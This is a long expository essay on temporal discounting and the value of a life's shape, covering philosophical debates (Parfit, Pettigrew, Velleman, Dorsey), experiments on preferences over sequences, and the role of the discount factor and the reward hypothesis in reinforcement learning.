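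The rates needn't be this extreme. In Ahmed's example, a person loses half of her memories and a fifth of her traits each day. Delaying a reward from tomorrow to the day after then reduces its weight by 32 percent, and delaying it one more day reduces the remaining weight by 28 percent. The weights would be exponential if every connection faded at the same rate, but people's connections don't, so a defense of discounting that works only in that case is of little use to them.

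Parfit might reply that trivial memories hardly matter, since he thought the next few days were all roughly equally close. That would remove most of the drop in the first hour, but it would not make the discount rate constant. If the weight is still 0.99 after five years, a constant rate would leave it at 0.90 after fifty, so someone who now cares half as much about her self fifty years away must discount faster after the first five years. Her weights have a different shape from the ones Ahmed describes, but they still aren't exponential.

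Ahmed considers whether *continuity* could rescue Parfit's view. A person is continuous with a later self if an unbroken chain of strong day-to-day connections links them, even if few direct connections survive. Continuity either holds or doesn't, and normally it holds for a whole life. Giving it a fixed share of the weight is therefore like adding a connection that never fades, so the rate still varies for the same reason as before. The person could instead weight each time by her confidence that she will still be continuous with the self who exists then. This may produce a constant rate, but it only allows for the risk of not surviving, so it gives her no reason to discount a pleasure that she is certain to enjoy.

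Another reply is that nobody knows how fast their memories and traits will fade, so a person might assume one overall rate. Ahmed answers that Parfit's standard should also apply to people who do know. Even people who don't know can tell that the rate will slow down if they know that character usually outlasts everyday memories.

### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew accepts Parfit's defense of discounting and agrees that people who discount in the way Parfit defends will typically be exploitable. He rejects two other steps in Ahmed's argument.

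Ahmed needs invariance, the condition that a person applies the same weights to the same delays on every date. Without it, she could discount at a varying rate and still keep to her plans by growing more patient at exactly the right pace. Ahmed finds this arbitrary, since it is hard to see why having lived longer should change how much tomorrow matters. Pettigrew replies that dates can differ in ways that affect connection. Alice may do nothing memorable on March 1, then start a new job or have her first child on September 1 and remember it. She is then more closely connected to her self of the next day on September 1 than she was on March 1, and on Parfit's view she may give that next day more weight.

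So reason doesn't require invariance. But as Pettigrew recognizes, most discounters can still be exploited. If all of Alice's days are alike, her weights will satisfy invariance and the trader can profit. Even if some days are more memorable than others, her patience need not change at the pace required to keep her plans stable.

His main reply is that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals this evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning Pettigrew prefers *Hamilton*, and he pays £5 for that ticket rather than take the other for free. By the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights* and pays another £5 to switch. He ends up £10 poorer, with a ticket he could have had for nothing. He loses the money without any discounting, just because his desires changed, like those of the concertgoer who lost interest in the music.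 If exploitability proved irrationality, every such change of desire would be irrational. The same argument would also count against Pettigrew's weighted average of selves, which will usually give different answers as a person gets older.

Ahmed could accept that conclusion, so Pettigrew also explains why exploitation is a poor test. The theatergoer has no particular reason to expect those two offers, and no other set of preferences would serve him better in every case. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved £10. But if the friend had offered one choice in the morning and no chance to switch, he would have chosen the ticket that was worse by his actual morning preferences.

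Pettigrew contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. A bettor might be 90 percent confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 percent confident that Andi is under six feet. He will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet, and for £4 he will sell a bet that costs him £10 if Andi is under six feet. He loses £15 if Andi's height is between the two and £5 otherwise. Pettigrew thinks this inconsistency is a real fault, because some consistent set of beliefs would earn the bettor more on average across all the bets he might face, however tall Andi is. That calculation requires a fixed measure of what the winnings are worth. No such measure exists when preferences change, because the morning self and the afternoon self value the tickets differently.

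Pettigrew's reply also covers Ahmed's case, even though all of the woman's selves agree on how good each reward is. They also agree that 60 and 60 is better than 59 and 54. But most choices give her more at one time and less at another. To score those, we need weights for the times, and her selves disagree about the weights.

Even so, the woman in the trading example differs from someone who has changed her mind. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011), discussing a different bias, observes that someone who was a liberal in youth and is a conservative in middle age no longer endorses her earlier preferences. The woman in the trading example approves of the same rule at both dates, and following it leaves her worse off at both of the times it affects. One can see a fault in that without condemning people who have changed their minds.

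Dougherty also concedes that the more we think of a person's selves as separate agents, the less reason there is to require them to agree. Someone convinced by Parfit already thinks of her distant selves a little like this, so the argument from exploitation is weak between selves decades apart. It is stronger over a year or less, because she is still closely connected to the self who will make the second trade. At most, the argument supports discounting at a constant rate, however steep, so it gives her no reason to weight all times equally.

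### Parfit's operations

People also care much less about a pain as soon as it is over. Weakening connection can't explain this, because a person is about as closely connected to herself yesterday as to herself tomorrow. In Parfit's best-known example, he wakes up in a hospital and asks the nurse about his operation. She knows that one patient had a ten-hour operation yesterday and another will have a one-hour operation later today, but she can't remember which one he is. Both operations are very painful, and patients have to stay awake to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterward they take a drug that makes them forget the last few hours.

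Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already suffered through a ten-hour operation rather than that he had a one-hour operation still to come, and he thought most people would share this preference. If each hour of suffering has a reward of −1, the longer operation makes the total for his life worse by 9. But the return counts only rewards from now on, so it is 0 if the ten-hour operation is over and −1 if the one-hour operation is still to come.

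The drug makes the comparison fair, since memories of pain can themselves be painful. In another version, Parfit has no drug and remembers suffering yesterday, but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and it is over, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. He would still prefer to have suffered for five hours.

The usual explanation for caring less about past pain is that we can't do anything about the past. Parfit replied that a prisoner who knows his captors will torture him this afternoon can't do anything about that either, yet he doesn't regard the torture as if it were already over. One could say that our attitudes follow a general rule, and that caring about the future is useful in most cases. But caring more about the near future is also useful, because we have less time to act on it. If usefulness justifies being relieved that a pain is past, it also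 partly justifies Proximus's greater concern for the near future.

The operations matter for the discount factor because, if it is rational to be relieved that ten hours of agony are over, then timing in itself is sometimes a reason to care less about a pain. Defenders of equal weighting say it never is. They must either explain why timing isn't a reason when the pain is a year away, or call the relief irrational too, which most people would find hard to believe.

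Parfit thought that we would be happier without this bias towards the future. He imagined a man called Timeless, who is as distressed to be reminded of a past month of agony as to learn of a future one, and as pleased by past enjoyments as by coming ones. Growing old would trouble Timeless less than it troubles us, because he would have more to look back on as he had less to look forward to. But Parfit also held that an attitude can be bad for a person without being irrational, and gave grief as an example.

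### Pain pumps, regret and changing prices

Dougherty's 2011 article describes a case in which the preference for pain to be over leaves a person worse off, even though nobody can move a pain into the past. On Monday she learns that she will have one of two equally likely courses of surgery. The early course is four painful hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course is three painful hours on Thursday. As in Parfit's case, a drug will stop her from remembering any operation, so on Wednesday she still won't know which course she is on.

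She also dislikes risk, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the good and bad outcomes. A doctor offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday, both of which change how long her pain lasts on Thursday.

| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain without pills | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Pain still to come on Wednesday, without pills | 1 hour | 3 hours |
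| Effect of Monday's pill | −29 minutes | +31 minutes |
| Effect of Wednesday's pill | +30 minutes | −30 minutes |
| Effect of both pills | +1 minute | +1 minute |

On Monday all the pain is in the future, so the early course is the bad outcome. She takes the first pill, which narrows the gap between the courses by an hour but adds one minute of pain on average. By Wednesday, Tuesday's pain no longer concerns her, and the late course has become the bad outcome. She takes the second pill too, because it narrows that gap without adding any pain on average. Together, the pills give her an extra minute of pain on either course. Knowing about both offers in advance doesn't change her choices, because each day she prefers to take that day's pill whether or not she takes the other.

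Dougherty sees four ways to respond. We could deny that a rational person must avoid such losses, deny that it is rational to dislike risk this much, deny that the bias toward the future is rational, or say that only the combination is irrational. Somewhat hesitantly, he concludes that the bias is irrational. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* argues instead that only the combination is. Other preferences are also fine individually but irrational together, such as preferring chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. Dougherty worries that we can see what is wrong with circular preferences, but nobody has explained why disliking risk should be incompatible with wanting pain to be over. The worry is fair, but it doesn't show that the bias is what we should give up.

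The philosophers Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan argued in 2015 that the bias also causes trouble for someone who wants to avoid regret. Suppose she can have a pleasure of 10 on Monday or a pleasure of 6 on Friday. If she chooses the 10, it will be over by Wednesday, and she will wish she still had the 6 to look forward to. To avoid this, she settles for the 6. But by Saturday both pleasures would be past, and if past pleasures still count for something, she would be glad to have chosen the 10. She goes wrong only if she chooses so as to avoid Wednesday's regret, and she could stop doing that without losing the bias.

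Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, tries to make an argument that doesn't rely on risk or regret. His character Victoria counts five hours of past pleasure or pain as equal to one hour in the future. She eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Beforehand she expects 50 minutes of pleasure, values each minute at a dollar, and plans to pay $50. Afterward the pleasure is past, so she leaves $10. Another day she decides that her fair share of clearing trash from a riverbank is five unpleasant hours. Once she has done them, they seem equal to only one hour of future work, so she goes back to do more.

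Dougherty thinks Victoria should keep one fixed exchange rate between pleasure and money. If she does, and a minute of future pleasure is worth a dollar to her, the same minute is still worth a dollar to her once it is over. Consistency then requires her to be indifferent between the past minute and the future one, so she can no longer be biased toward the future.

A biased person can resist this by separating what she should pay from what she would now prefer. She can decide on a fair price before the meal, pay it afterward because she has already decided, and still be sorry the meal is over. Victoria gets into trouble because she reopens each decision and settles it by how she feels at that moment. Dougherty wants more than a stable price because he thinks a person's past and future selves are all equally her and should share one point of view. He admits that she could resist this if there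 were breaks in identity between those selves, so his argument depends partly on the question that divides Parfit from his critics.

### What people prefer in experiments

Victoria is invented, but Dougherty cites experiments by the psychologists Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, published in 2008, as evidence that people do make different decisions about an experience before and after it. Researchers have since asked people directly about past and future pain. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these studies. In one, people imagined being an astronaut whose ship would serve a hated meal once during a long voyage. Most hoped to hear that the meal had been served yesterday rather than that it was due tomorrow. In a similar study, most people preferred ten bad events in the past to one in the future.

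Memory makes a large difference. In a 2022 study by Ruth Lee and others, most adults preferred ten painful events in the past to one in the future if they would never remember the past ones, as in Parfit's case. If their memories would soon return, they showed no clear preference. Whether people think they can act also seems to matter. In another study that Shardlow and colleagues describe, participants gave fewer future-biased answers when they imagined being able to change the past. This gives some support to the explanation that Parfit rejected, though it may explain why people have the bias without showing that the bias is rational.

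Shardlow and colleagues then tested how people weigh pain against the memory of it. They asked 325 adults to imagine having a disease with two forms, each with a different painful but fully effective treatment. One treatment lasts an hour, and the patient remembers it after a night's sleep. The other lasts ten hours, and the patient never remembers it. Some participants imagined that the treatment was already over, and others that it was still to come. Some said which treatment they hoped to learn was theirs, and others said which patient they would rather be.

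| Treatment | Question | Participants | Preferred ten forgotten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still to come | What do you hope to hear? | 79 | 11 (14%) |
| Still to come | Who would you rather be? | 84 | 8 (10%) |
| Already over | What do you hope to hear? | 81 | 33 (41%) |
| Already over | Who would you rather be? | 81 | 22 (27%) |

People were much more willing to accept the ten hours when they were in the past, as we would expect if past pain counts for less. But if past pain counted for nothing, as the return implies, the ten forgotten hours should have been the obvious choice once the treatment was over, because the only unpleasantness still to come would be the memory of the shorter treatment. Most participants still preferred the single hour, so they probably gave past pain some weight. The 41 percent is harder to interpret, because it is statistically indistinguishable from an even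 split and participants couldn't say they were indifferent.

Experiments have also weakened one argument against the bias. Some philosophers think it arbitrary because people seem to have it about their own pains but not about the pains of others who are far away. Greene et al. (2021) looked for this difference and didn't find it. They did find that people treated good and bad events differently, which they suggest might support a new argument for neutrality between past and future.

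## Whether the order of good and bad moments matters, 1991 to 2025

Someone could count past and future pains equally, give every year of her life the same weight, and still doubt that the value of her life is the sum of its moments. She might think the order of the good and bad times also matters.

### Velleman's two lives

The philosopher David Velleman made the best-known case for this view in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He imagined two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then rises to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides into disaster and a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so with γ = 1 the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still say that the rising life is better.

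Unequal weights could produce the same verdict. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin in which the five twenty-year stages of one life are worth 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another life has the same values in reverse. Both total 250. If each stage counts for 10 percent more than the one before, the rising life totals 328 and the falling one 282. The philosopher Michael Slote had similarly suggested that goods count for more when they come late in life.

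Velleman doubts that people care about lateness itself. He imagines a politician who knows nothing about his life except that he will have ten successful years, and who can choose to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent, and would have a strong preference only if he learned that early success would lead to a sudden decline and late success would follow a slow rise. Weighting moments by when they occur also implies that a happy enough childhood can make up for any disaster in middle age, and Velleman doesn't think we read biographies that way.

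Velleman's example of two marriages is harder for a defender of adding. In one life, ten bad years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the couple stay together and the same ten bad years lead to a happy marriage. If each bad year is worth −2 and each of the next thirty is worth 3, both lives total 70. The rewards have the same sizes and dates in both lives, so no formula that uses only rewards and dates can rank one life above the other, whatever weights it applies. Velleman thinks the second life may be better, because its bad years became the foundation of its happiness instead of a dead loss.

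The divorced person might be worse off because she once wanted her first marriage to succeed. To test this explanation, Velleman adds that in both lives she had also longed, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending then fulfills one old desire and frustrates another. He still prefers the life in which her efforts paid off.

### Putting the story into the moments

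Defenders of adding usually reply that the description leaves out part of what the later moments contain. A woman who has climbed out of poverty feels pride and relief in old age, and a woman who has lost everything feels regret. These feelings belong in the rewards for the times when they occur, and including them makes the two lives' totals unequal. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* reports a dilemma from the philosopher Fred Feldman, who defends a version of hedonism. If someone notices the direction of her life, the sum already includes her pleasure or distress about it, and if she never notices, it is hard to see how the direction made her life better or worse.

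Velleman anticipated the objection that people who prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse don't really accept that the two totals are equal. He answered that, if asked why, they would mention the trend and wouldn't claim that the highs and lows of old age are more extreme. This is only a guess about what people would say, and they may not know what is influencing them. It is hard to imagine a miserable old age after a brilliant youth without also imagining some bitterness, which would lower that life's total.

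*It's Not the Slope that Matters* offers another explanation, using Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and ages backward. Suppose his infancy is worth 2, his childhood 5, his young adulthood 10, his middle age 15 and his old age 20. The total is 52 whether he lives these stages forward or backward. But at any moment, a Button who ages normally has better things ahead and worse things behind. People want both, and can do so without caring about the slope of a whole life.

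The essay also describes a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. Refusing in order to keep an upward slope would be strange, but someone who values the slope can also accept, as long as she values it less than five happy years. A fairer test would be a genie who reorders the past without changing the total well-being, and people's intuitions about that case are much less clear.

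None of this lets someone who judges a life by adding up how good its days are rank one marriage above the other, because Velleman stipulates that the days are equally good. Anyone who takes this view must say that the two lives are equally good as well. That is reasonable if something can be good for a person only by being good for them at some time, but this is the point in dispute.

Dorsey tries to account for the story of a life while still adding up the value of its moments. Winning the Heisman Trophy, an award for college football players, is better for someone who has trained for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and happens to win. Dorsey concludes that a moment's value can depend on its relations to other times, and that we can still add up the moments. Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, objects that a moment's value would then depend on later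 events as well as earlier ones. Suppose the winner becomes so insufferable that he loses all his friends a year later. For the sum to reflect this, the win must have been worth less than it seemed, because of something that hadn't happened yet. Brown finds this implausible, and it would mean that nobody could know how well their life was going until it was over.

Brown also argues that Dorsey's solution undermines the example that made shape seem important. If the numbers in Velleman's mirror lives leave out the value of each life's story, the lives were never equal, and preferring one is not puzzling. If the numbers include that value, adding them implies that the lives are equally good, which Velleman's readers were supposed to reject. This is a problem for Dorsey, who wants shape to matter and a life's value to be the sum of the value of its moments, but not for Feldman, who accepts that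 shape has no value of its own.

### A taste for variety

Order can also matter over a few days, even when no life story is involved. In *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Callender describes a person who prefers the menu fish, vegetables, fish to the menu vegetables, fish, vegetables, but never wants fish twice in a row. He argues against stationarity by adding another fish dinner at the start of both menus. The person's preferences also violate the independence that additivity needs, which we can show by keeping the dates fixed and changing only Monday's dinner.

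| Monday's dinner, whichever menu she picks | Menu she prefers for Tuesday to Thursday |
|---|---|
| vegetables | fish, vegetables, fish |
| fish | vegetables, fish, vegetables |

No sum of daily rewards matches her preferences in both rows of the table. If fish has a reward of 5 and vegetables 4, the menu with two fish dinners scores higher, 14 to 13, whatever she eats on Monday. Other weights for the four days might reverse that result, but they would reverse it for both rows. Koopmans's conditions therefore exclude her preferences, as do similar axioms for artificial agents.

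Callender stipulates that she would enjoy the second fish dinner as much as the first. If she enjoyed it less, its reward would be lower and the sum would work. We could still save the sum, as with the wine drinker, by recording what she ate the day before and giving "fish after fish" a reward of 2, but that 2 would no longer measure her enjoyment of the dinner. Someone who thinks that only enjoyment counts can say that the pattern adds nothing to her good, though she is free to want it. Callender sees nothing irrational in wanting it, and it's hard to disagree. So adding up rewards may correctly measure how pleasant her week was without correctly describing what she rationally prefers.

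### What people choose when they see a whole sequence

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Most preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those who did, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they chose the order of a French and a Greek dinner, 57 percent put the French dinner second. At least 37 percent must therefore have wanted the French dinner sooner when it was offered alone but second when it was paired with the Greek one.

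No pair of weights fits both preferences. Suppose the French dinner is worth 10 and the Greek one 6, and the two months have weights w₁ and w₂. Having the French dinner second gives 6w₁ + 10w₂, and having it first gives 10w₁ + 6w₂. Preferring the French dinner second therefore requires w₂ to be greater than w₁. If we treat this as a judgment about time, the later month counts for more, so the discount rate is negative and γ is above 1. But wanting a single French dinner sooner requires w₁ to be greater than w₂.

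The result was similar when an ordinary dinner at home replaced the Greek one. Most people eat at home on most nights, so mentioning it barely changed the options. But it reminded the students that they were choosing a sequence, and many of them changed their minds, so it is risky to treat either answer as their settled view of what is good for them.

The researchers also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with former colleagues they liked and another with an abrasive aunt who cooked horribly.

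| When the two weekends fall | Share who would see the aunt first |
|---|---|
| this weekend and next weekend | 90% |
| this weekend and 26 weeks from now | 52% |
| 26 and 27 weeks from now | 83% |

People care more about improvement when the two events are close enough to seem like parts of one sequence. Dorsey, however, thinks a weekend with a great Friday followed by a hangover is just as good as one with a hangover followed by a great Sunday. The two results may be compatible, because Dorsey is judging the weekends as a whole, while the museum visitors were planning ahead and could spare themselves a week of dreading the aunt. Dread is unpleasant while it lasts, so a model that adds up reward can include it.

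In a larger test, 52 visitors rated all 30 possible orders of five weekends, one very enjoyable, two moderately enjoyable and two boring. Loewenstein and Prelec fitted a discount factor to each person's ratings, and it was above 1 for 65 percent of the visitors. The average was 1.23, a discount rate of about −19 percent a week, which would make the fifth weekend count 2.3 times as much as the first. But the predicted ratings had an average correlation of only 0.38 with the actual ones. A formula with separate terms for improvement and for spreading out the good weekends raised this to 0.52.

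People's favorite order helps explain why. If 2 is the best kind of weekend and 0 a boring one, the order 1, 0, 1, 0, 2 got the highest average rating, 7.3 out of 10. The steady rise 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 scored 6.1, and the steady decline 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 scored 3.3. People wanted a good ending, but also something to enjoy along the way.

This wish to spread things out violates independence. Another 51 visitors chose between plans for five Saturday dinners. When the plans had one French dinner and four meals at home, 88 percent preferred the French dinner on the third Saturday to having it on the first. When both plans also ended with a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51 percent preferred the French dinner on the first Saturday. Under independence, the lobster dinner should not have affected the choice because it was the same in both plans, but at least 39 percent of people changed their answer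 because of it.

Wang (2026) offers a general explanation for such effects in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*. He proposes that people pay more attention to large rewards, and less to each reward when there are more of them. In his model, the value of a sequence is still a weighted sum, but each weight depends on the other rewards, so the sum is not additive in the sense that Velleman and Callender dispute.

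Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people like improvement because they savor what is coming, get used to what they have and dislike losing it, and remember endings best. Savoring and disappointment are themselves satisfactions and dissatisfactions. If these feelings explain the preference, a rising sequence contains more satisfaction than you can see from a list of the dinners, and Feldman's reply is correct. The surveys can't settle this, because people only imagined the events and nobody measured how they would have felt.

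The preference also seems to depend on what people receive. *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a small classroom survey in which an overwhelming majority preferred getting 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks to getting the same amounts in the opposite order. This is sensible with money, since anyone who gets the larger sum first can save some of it and still spend more later.

### The longer cold-water trial

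In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people experience the sequences before choosing between them. Thirty-two male students each held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half had the longer trial first. When asked which trial they wanted to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a second experiment.

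After a minute, discomfort was about 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 14 in both trials. In the longer trial, it then fell by 2.65 on average. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly between the two trials.

These choices fit a simple rule in which people judge an episode by the average of its worst and last moments and largely ignore its length. The short trial scores about 8.4 by this rule and the long one about 7.0, so the long one seems less bad. But adding up the discomfort makes the long trial worse, because it included everything in the short trial plus 30 more unpleasant seconds.

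Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. The students mostly knew which trial had lasted longer, but they said, wrongly, that it had caused less discomfort overall. The researchers also doubt that anyone with a hand in the water would have refused a towel after 60 seconds. On this interpretation, the students preferred the trial they remembered as less unpleasant, although it had caused more discomfort. A less painful memory may have later benefits, which a full sum would include, but nothing the students said suggested they were accepting extra pain to get them.

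The same conflict could arise in medicine. If a doctor adds a few minutes of milder pain to the end of a procedure, patients may remember it as less bad. Few would agree to this in advance, but the experiment suggests that most who had tried both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference the doctor should respect.

The cold-water experiment shows that a good ending can make people judge an episode more favorably even when it was worse to live through, which is a reason for caution about the intuition that a life should end well. But the experiment doesn't establish that Velleman's readers are making the students' mistake. The readers have both lives in front of them and aren't relying on memory, and 90 seconds of cold water has no story to redeem the pain.

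The students broke the rule that adding bad moments makes an experience worse and adding good ones makes it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) say this rule has "the force of a logical principle". It is weaker than additivity, because one can accept it without measuring the whole experience by a sum. Velleman's view still conflicts with it when the experience is a whole life. He thinks a person can reasonably be willing to die with a few good months still ahead of her if an earlier death would make a better ending.

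### Rising sequences and prediction errors

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a mechanism that might explain the taste for improvement. Many learning systems keep an estimate, V̂, of the return they can expect from each situation. After a step, the *prediction error* δ measures how much better things went than the estimate implied:

δ₀ = r₀ + γV̂₁ − V̂₀

Here r₀ is the reward for the step, and V̂₀ and V̂₁ are the estimates before and after it. Gershman suggests that people and machines choose goals so as to maximize the expected discounted sum of these errors:

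U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

As an agent moves toward a goal, the prediction error is roughly the rate at which the estimated value rises. Gershman infers that an agent maximizing U will prefer rewards that increase over time.

The formula supports this less than it seems to. Each estimate after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving U = V − V̂₀, where V is the true expected return. When γ is 0.9, the rising days worth 1, 5 and 9 have a return of 12.79, and the falling days worth 9, 5 and 1 have a return of 14.31. If a person begins with an estimate of 10 in both cases, U is 2.79 for the rising days and 4.31 for the falling ones. She prefers the falling days, as an ordinary discounter would, because she has subtracted the same number from both returns.

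The rising days come out ahead only if she expects sufficiently less from them at the start. Suppose she assumes that every day will be like the first:

| Days | Return V | Estimate at the start | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | 12.79 | 2.71 | 10.08 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 13.55 | 13.55 | 0 |
| 9, 5, 1 | 14.31 | 24.39 | −10.08 |

This could describe someone who gets used to her salary and is pleased by every raise. It fits the surveys less well, because Loewenstein and Prelec told people the whole sequence in advance. If a person's estimates are accurate, U is 0 for every sequence and gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

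Even where the mechanism works, it explains the preference but doesn't justify it. Gershman asks how an agent can keep finding new goals within its reach, not what makes a person's life go well. Lowering the initial estimate also raises U as much as increasing the return by the same amount, so someone who lowered her expectations by 5 would raise U by 5 even though nothing better had happened to her.

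She might enjoy the surprise. Gershman cites a 2014 gambling experiment in which recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. But if a pleasant surprise is a satisfaction, someone who defends adding up moments can count it on the day it happens. U is also a discounted sum, so an agent that maximizes it still adds up moments, using surprises instead of rewards.

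## From the discounted sum to axioms for reward, 1957 to 2026

A model of an agent that adds up rewards or surprises has to specify what the agent can do at each moment and what may happen next. Almost all of reinforcement learning uses one such model, the *Markov decision process*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman described in 1957. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) quotes Bellman's remark that it arose "in connection with an equipment replacement problem", and notes that nobody had shown it to suit goals in general. Researchers have since worked out, in several papers, what conditions a goal must meet for the model to fit it.

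### States, actions and Bellman's equation

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state, a reward for taking each action in each state, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *value* V of a state is the expected return from that state under the best policy.

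Suppose a factory owner has one machine, which is either good or worn. A good machine earns 19 in a year and has an even chance of being worn by the next year. A worn machine earns 6 and stays worn. The owner can also spend a year replacing a worn machine, which costs her 10 and gives her a good one the year after. Her discount factor γ is 0.9.

She has endlessly many plans to compare, such as replacing every worn machine at once or running each one for three years first. Bellman's equation avoids this by looking only one step ahead:

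V(state) = the largest, over the available actions, of [reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

In this example V(good) is 100 and V(worn) is 80, and we can check that these numbers satisfy the equation.

| State and action | Reward now | γ × expected value of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run it | 19 | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 100 |
| Worn, run it | 6 | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 78 |
| Worn, replace it | −10 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 80 |

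Replacing a worn machine is better by 2, so she should do it every time. With γ = 0.5, she should keep running the worn machine, because the good years after a replacement would count for too little.

The equation works because everything after the first term of a return is γ times the return that starts one step later: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …). Next year the owner will face the same kind of problem with the same γ, so she will have no reason to revise her policy. This is the consistency that Strotz proved for exponential weights. The equation also saves a lot of work, because a program can store one number for each state instead of a plan for every possible future.

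### Why engineers set γ below 1

Discounting keeps endless returns finite and also makes the calculation stable. The owner can find the values by guessing 0 for both states and repeatedly applying Bellman's equation to improve the guesses. Each round reduces the largest error by at least a tenth, so it falls from 100 at the start to at most about 0.5 after 50 rounds. With γ = 1 she has no such guarantee. Values of γ close to 1 are also a problem, because small changes in γ then have large effects. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant endless reward worth over 10 percent more.

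An engineer may also use γ for the chance that the process continues, as with the concert series that might fold. If the factory has a 10 percent chance of closing permanently at the end of each year, an owner who gives every year equal weight should make the same choices as one who discounts with γ = 0.9 and whose factory never closes. The factory lasts 1/(1 − γ) = 10 years on average.

A constant γ is a poor model of survival, however, if some actions are more dangerous than others. Running a worn machine might make a fatal accident more likely, and then the future should count for less after that action than after a replacement. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount vary with the transition, meaning the step from one state to the next. The return becomes

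r₀ + γ₁r₁ + γ₁γ₂r₂ + …

where each γ belongs to a particular transition. This gives tasks that end and tasks that continue forever a single description. In a series of chess games, for example, a designer can set γ to 1 during a game and to 0 at checkmate, so that nothing in the next game affects how the program plays this one.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan write in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the hypothesis was originally meant to organize people's thinking, but that the field now often takes it for granted.

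The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't define "goal". In later papers, a goal is a ranking of possible courses of events and of gambles among them, and the question is which rankings a sum of rewards can reproduce. Koopmans had asked a similar question about streams of consumption, but his streams involved no chance. Choices between gambles also show how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. If she would give up a guaranteed 6 for an even chance of 10 or nothing, her preference for 10 over 6 is stronger than her preference for 6 over nothing, which we couldn't learn from her ranking of the three alone.

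### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis imagines someone who will walk forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns values to some plans that include jumps, and these values don't look irrational.

If γ is 0.9 and the three paths are the only states, the values of five plans determine the reward for every kind of step. A plan is worth its first reward plus 0.9 times the value of what follows, so subtracting the second term from the plan's value gives the first reward.

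| Plan | Assigned value | Reward that its first step must have |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 |
| Jump from middle to low at once | 80 | 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10 |
| Walk one step in the middle, then jump | 70 | 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 |
| Jump from high to middle, then to low | 70 | 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 |
| Walk one step on the high path, then jump twice | 60 | 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 |

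Each step along the middle path has a reward of −2, so staying there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Each step along the high path has a reward of −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. The assigned values were 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path, so the model gets both values wrong and reverses their order. Changing γ doesn't fix the order, because the middle path comes out ahead for every γ below 1.

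The values do fit if γ can vary from step to step. In one solution, a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a γ of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step in the middle has a reward of 0 and a γ of 0.875, and a step on the low path keeps its reward of 10 and γ of 0.9. It is as if the high path had a fine view but a 50% chance of ending the walk at each step.

The damage from a fixed γ is limited. The best plan from the high path is to jump down twice right away, and the fixed model gives that plan its correct value of 70. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1 we can choose rewards that give the best policy and its value correctly, so a perfect agent would be unaffected. But people and most programs haven't found the best policy. They may have to choose between two inferior plans, and a fixed γ could lead them to pick the worse one. The example shows that a fixed γ can't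 express every reasonable goal, but because Pitis made up the values, it doesn't show how often real goals are like this.

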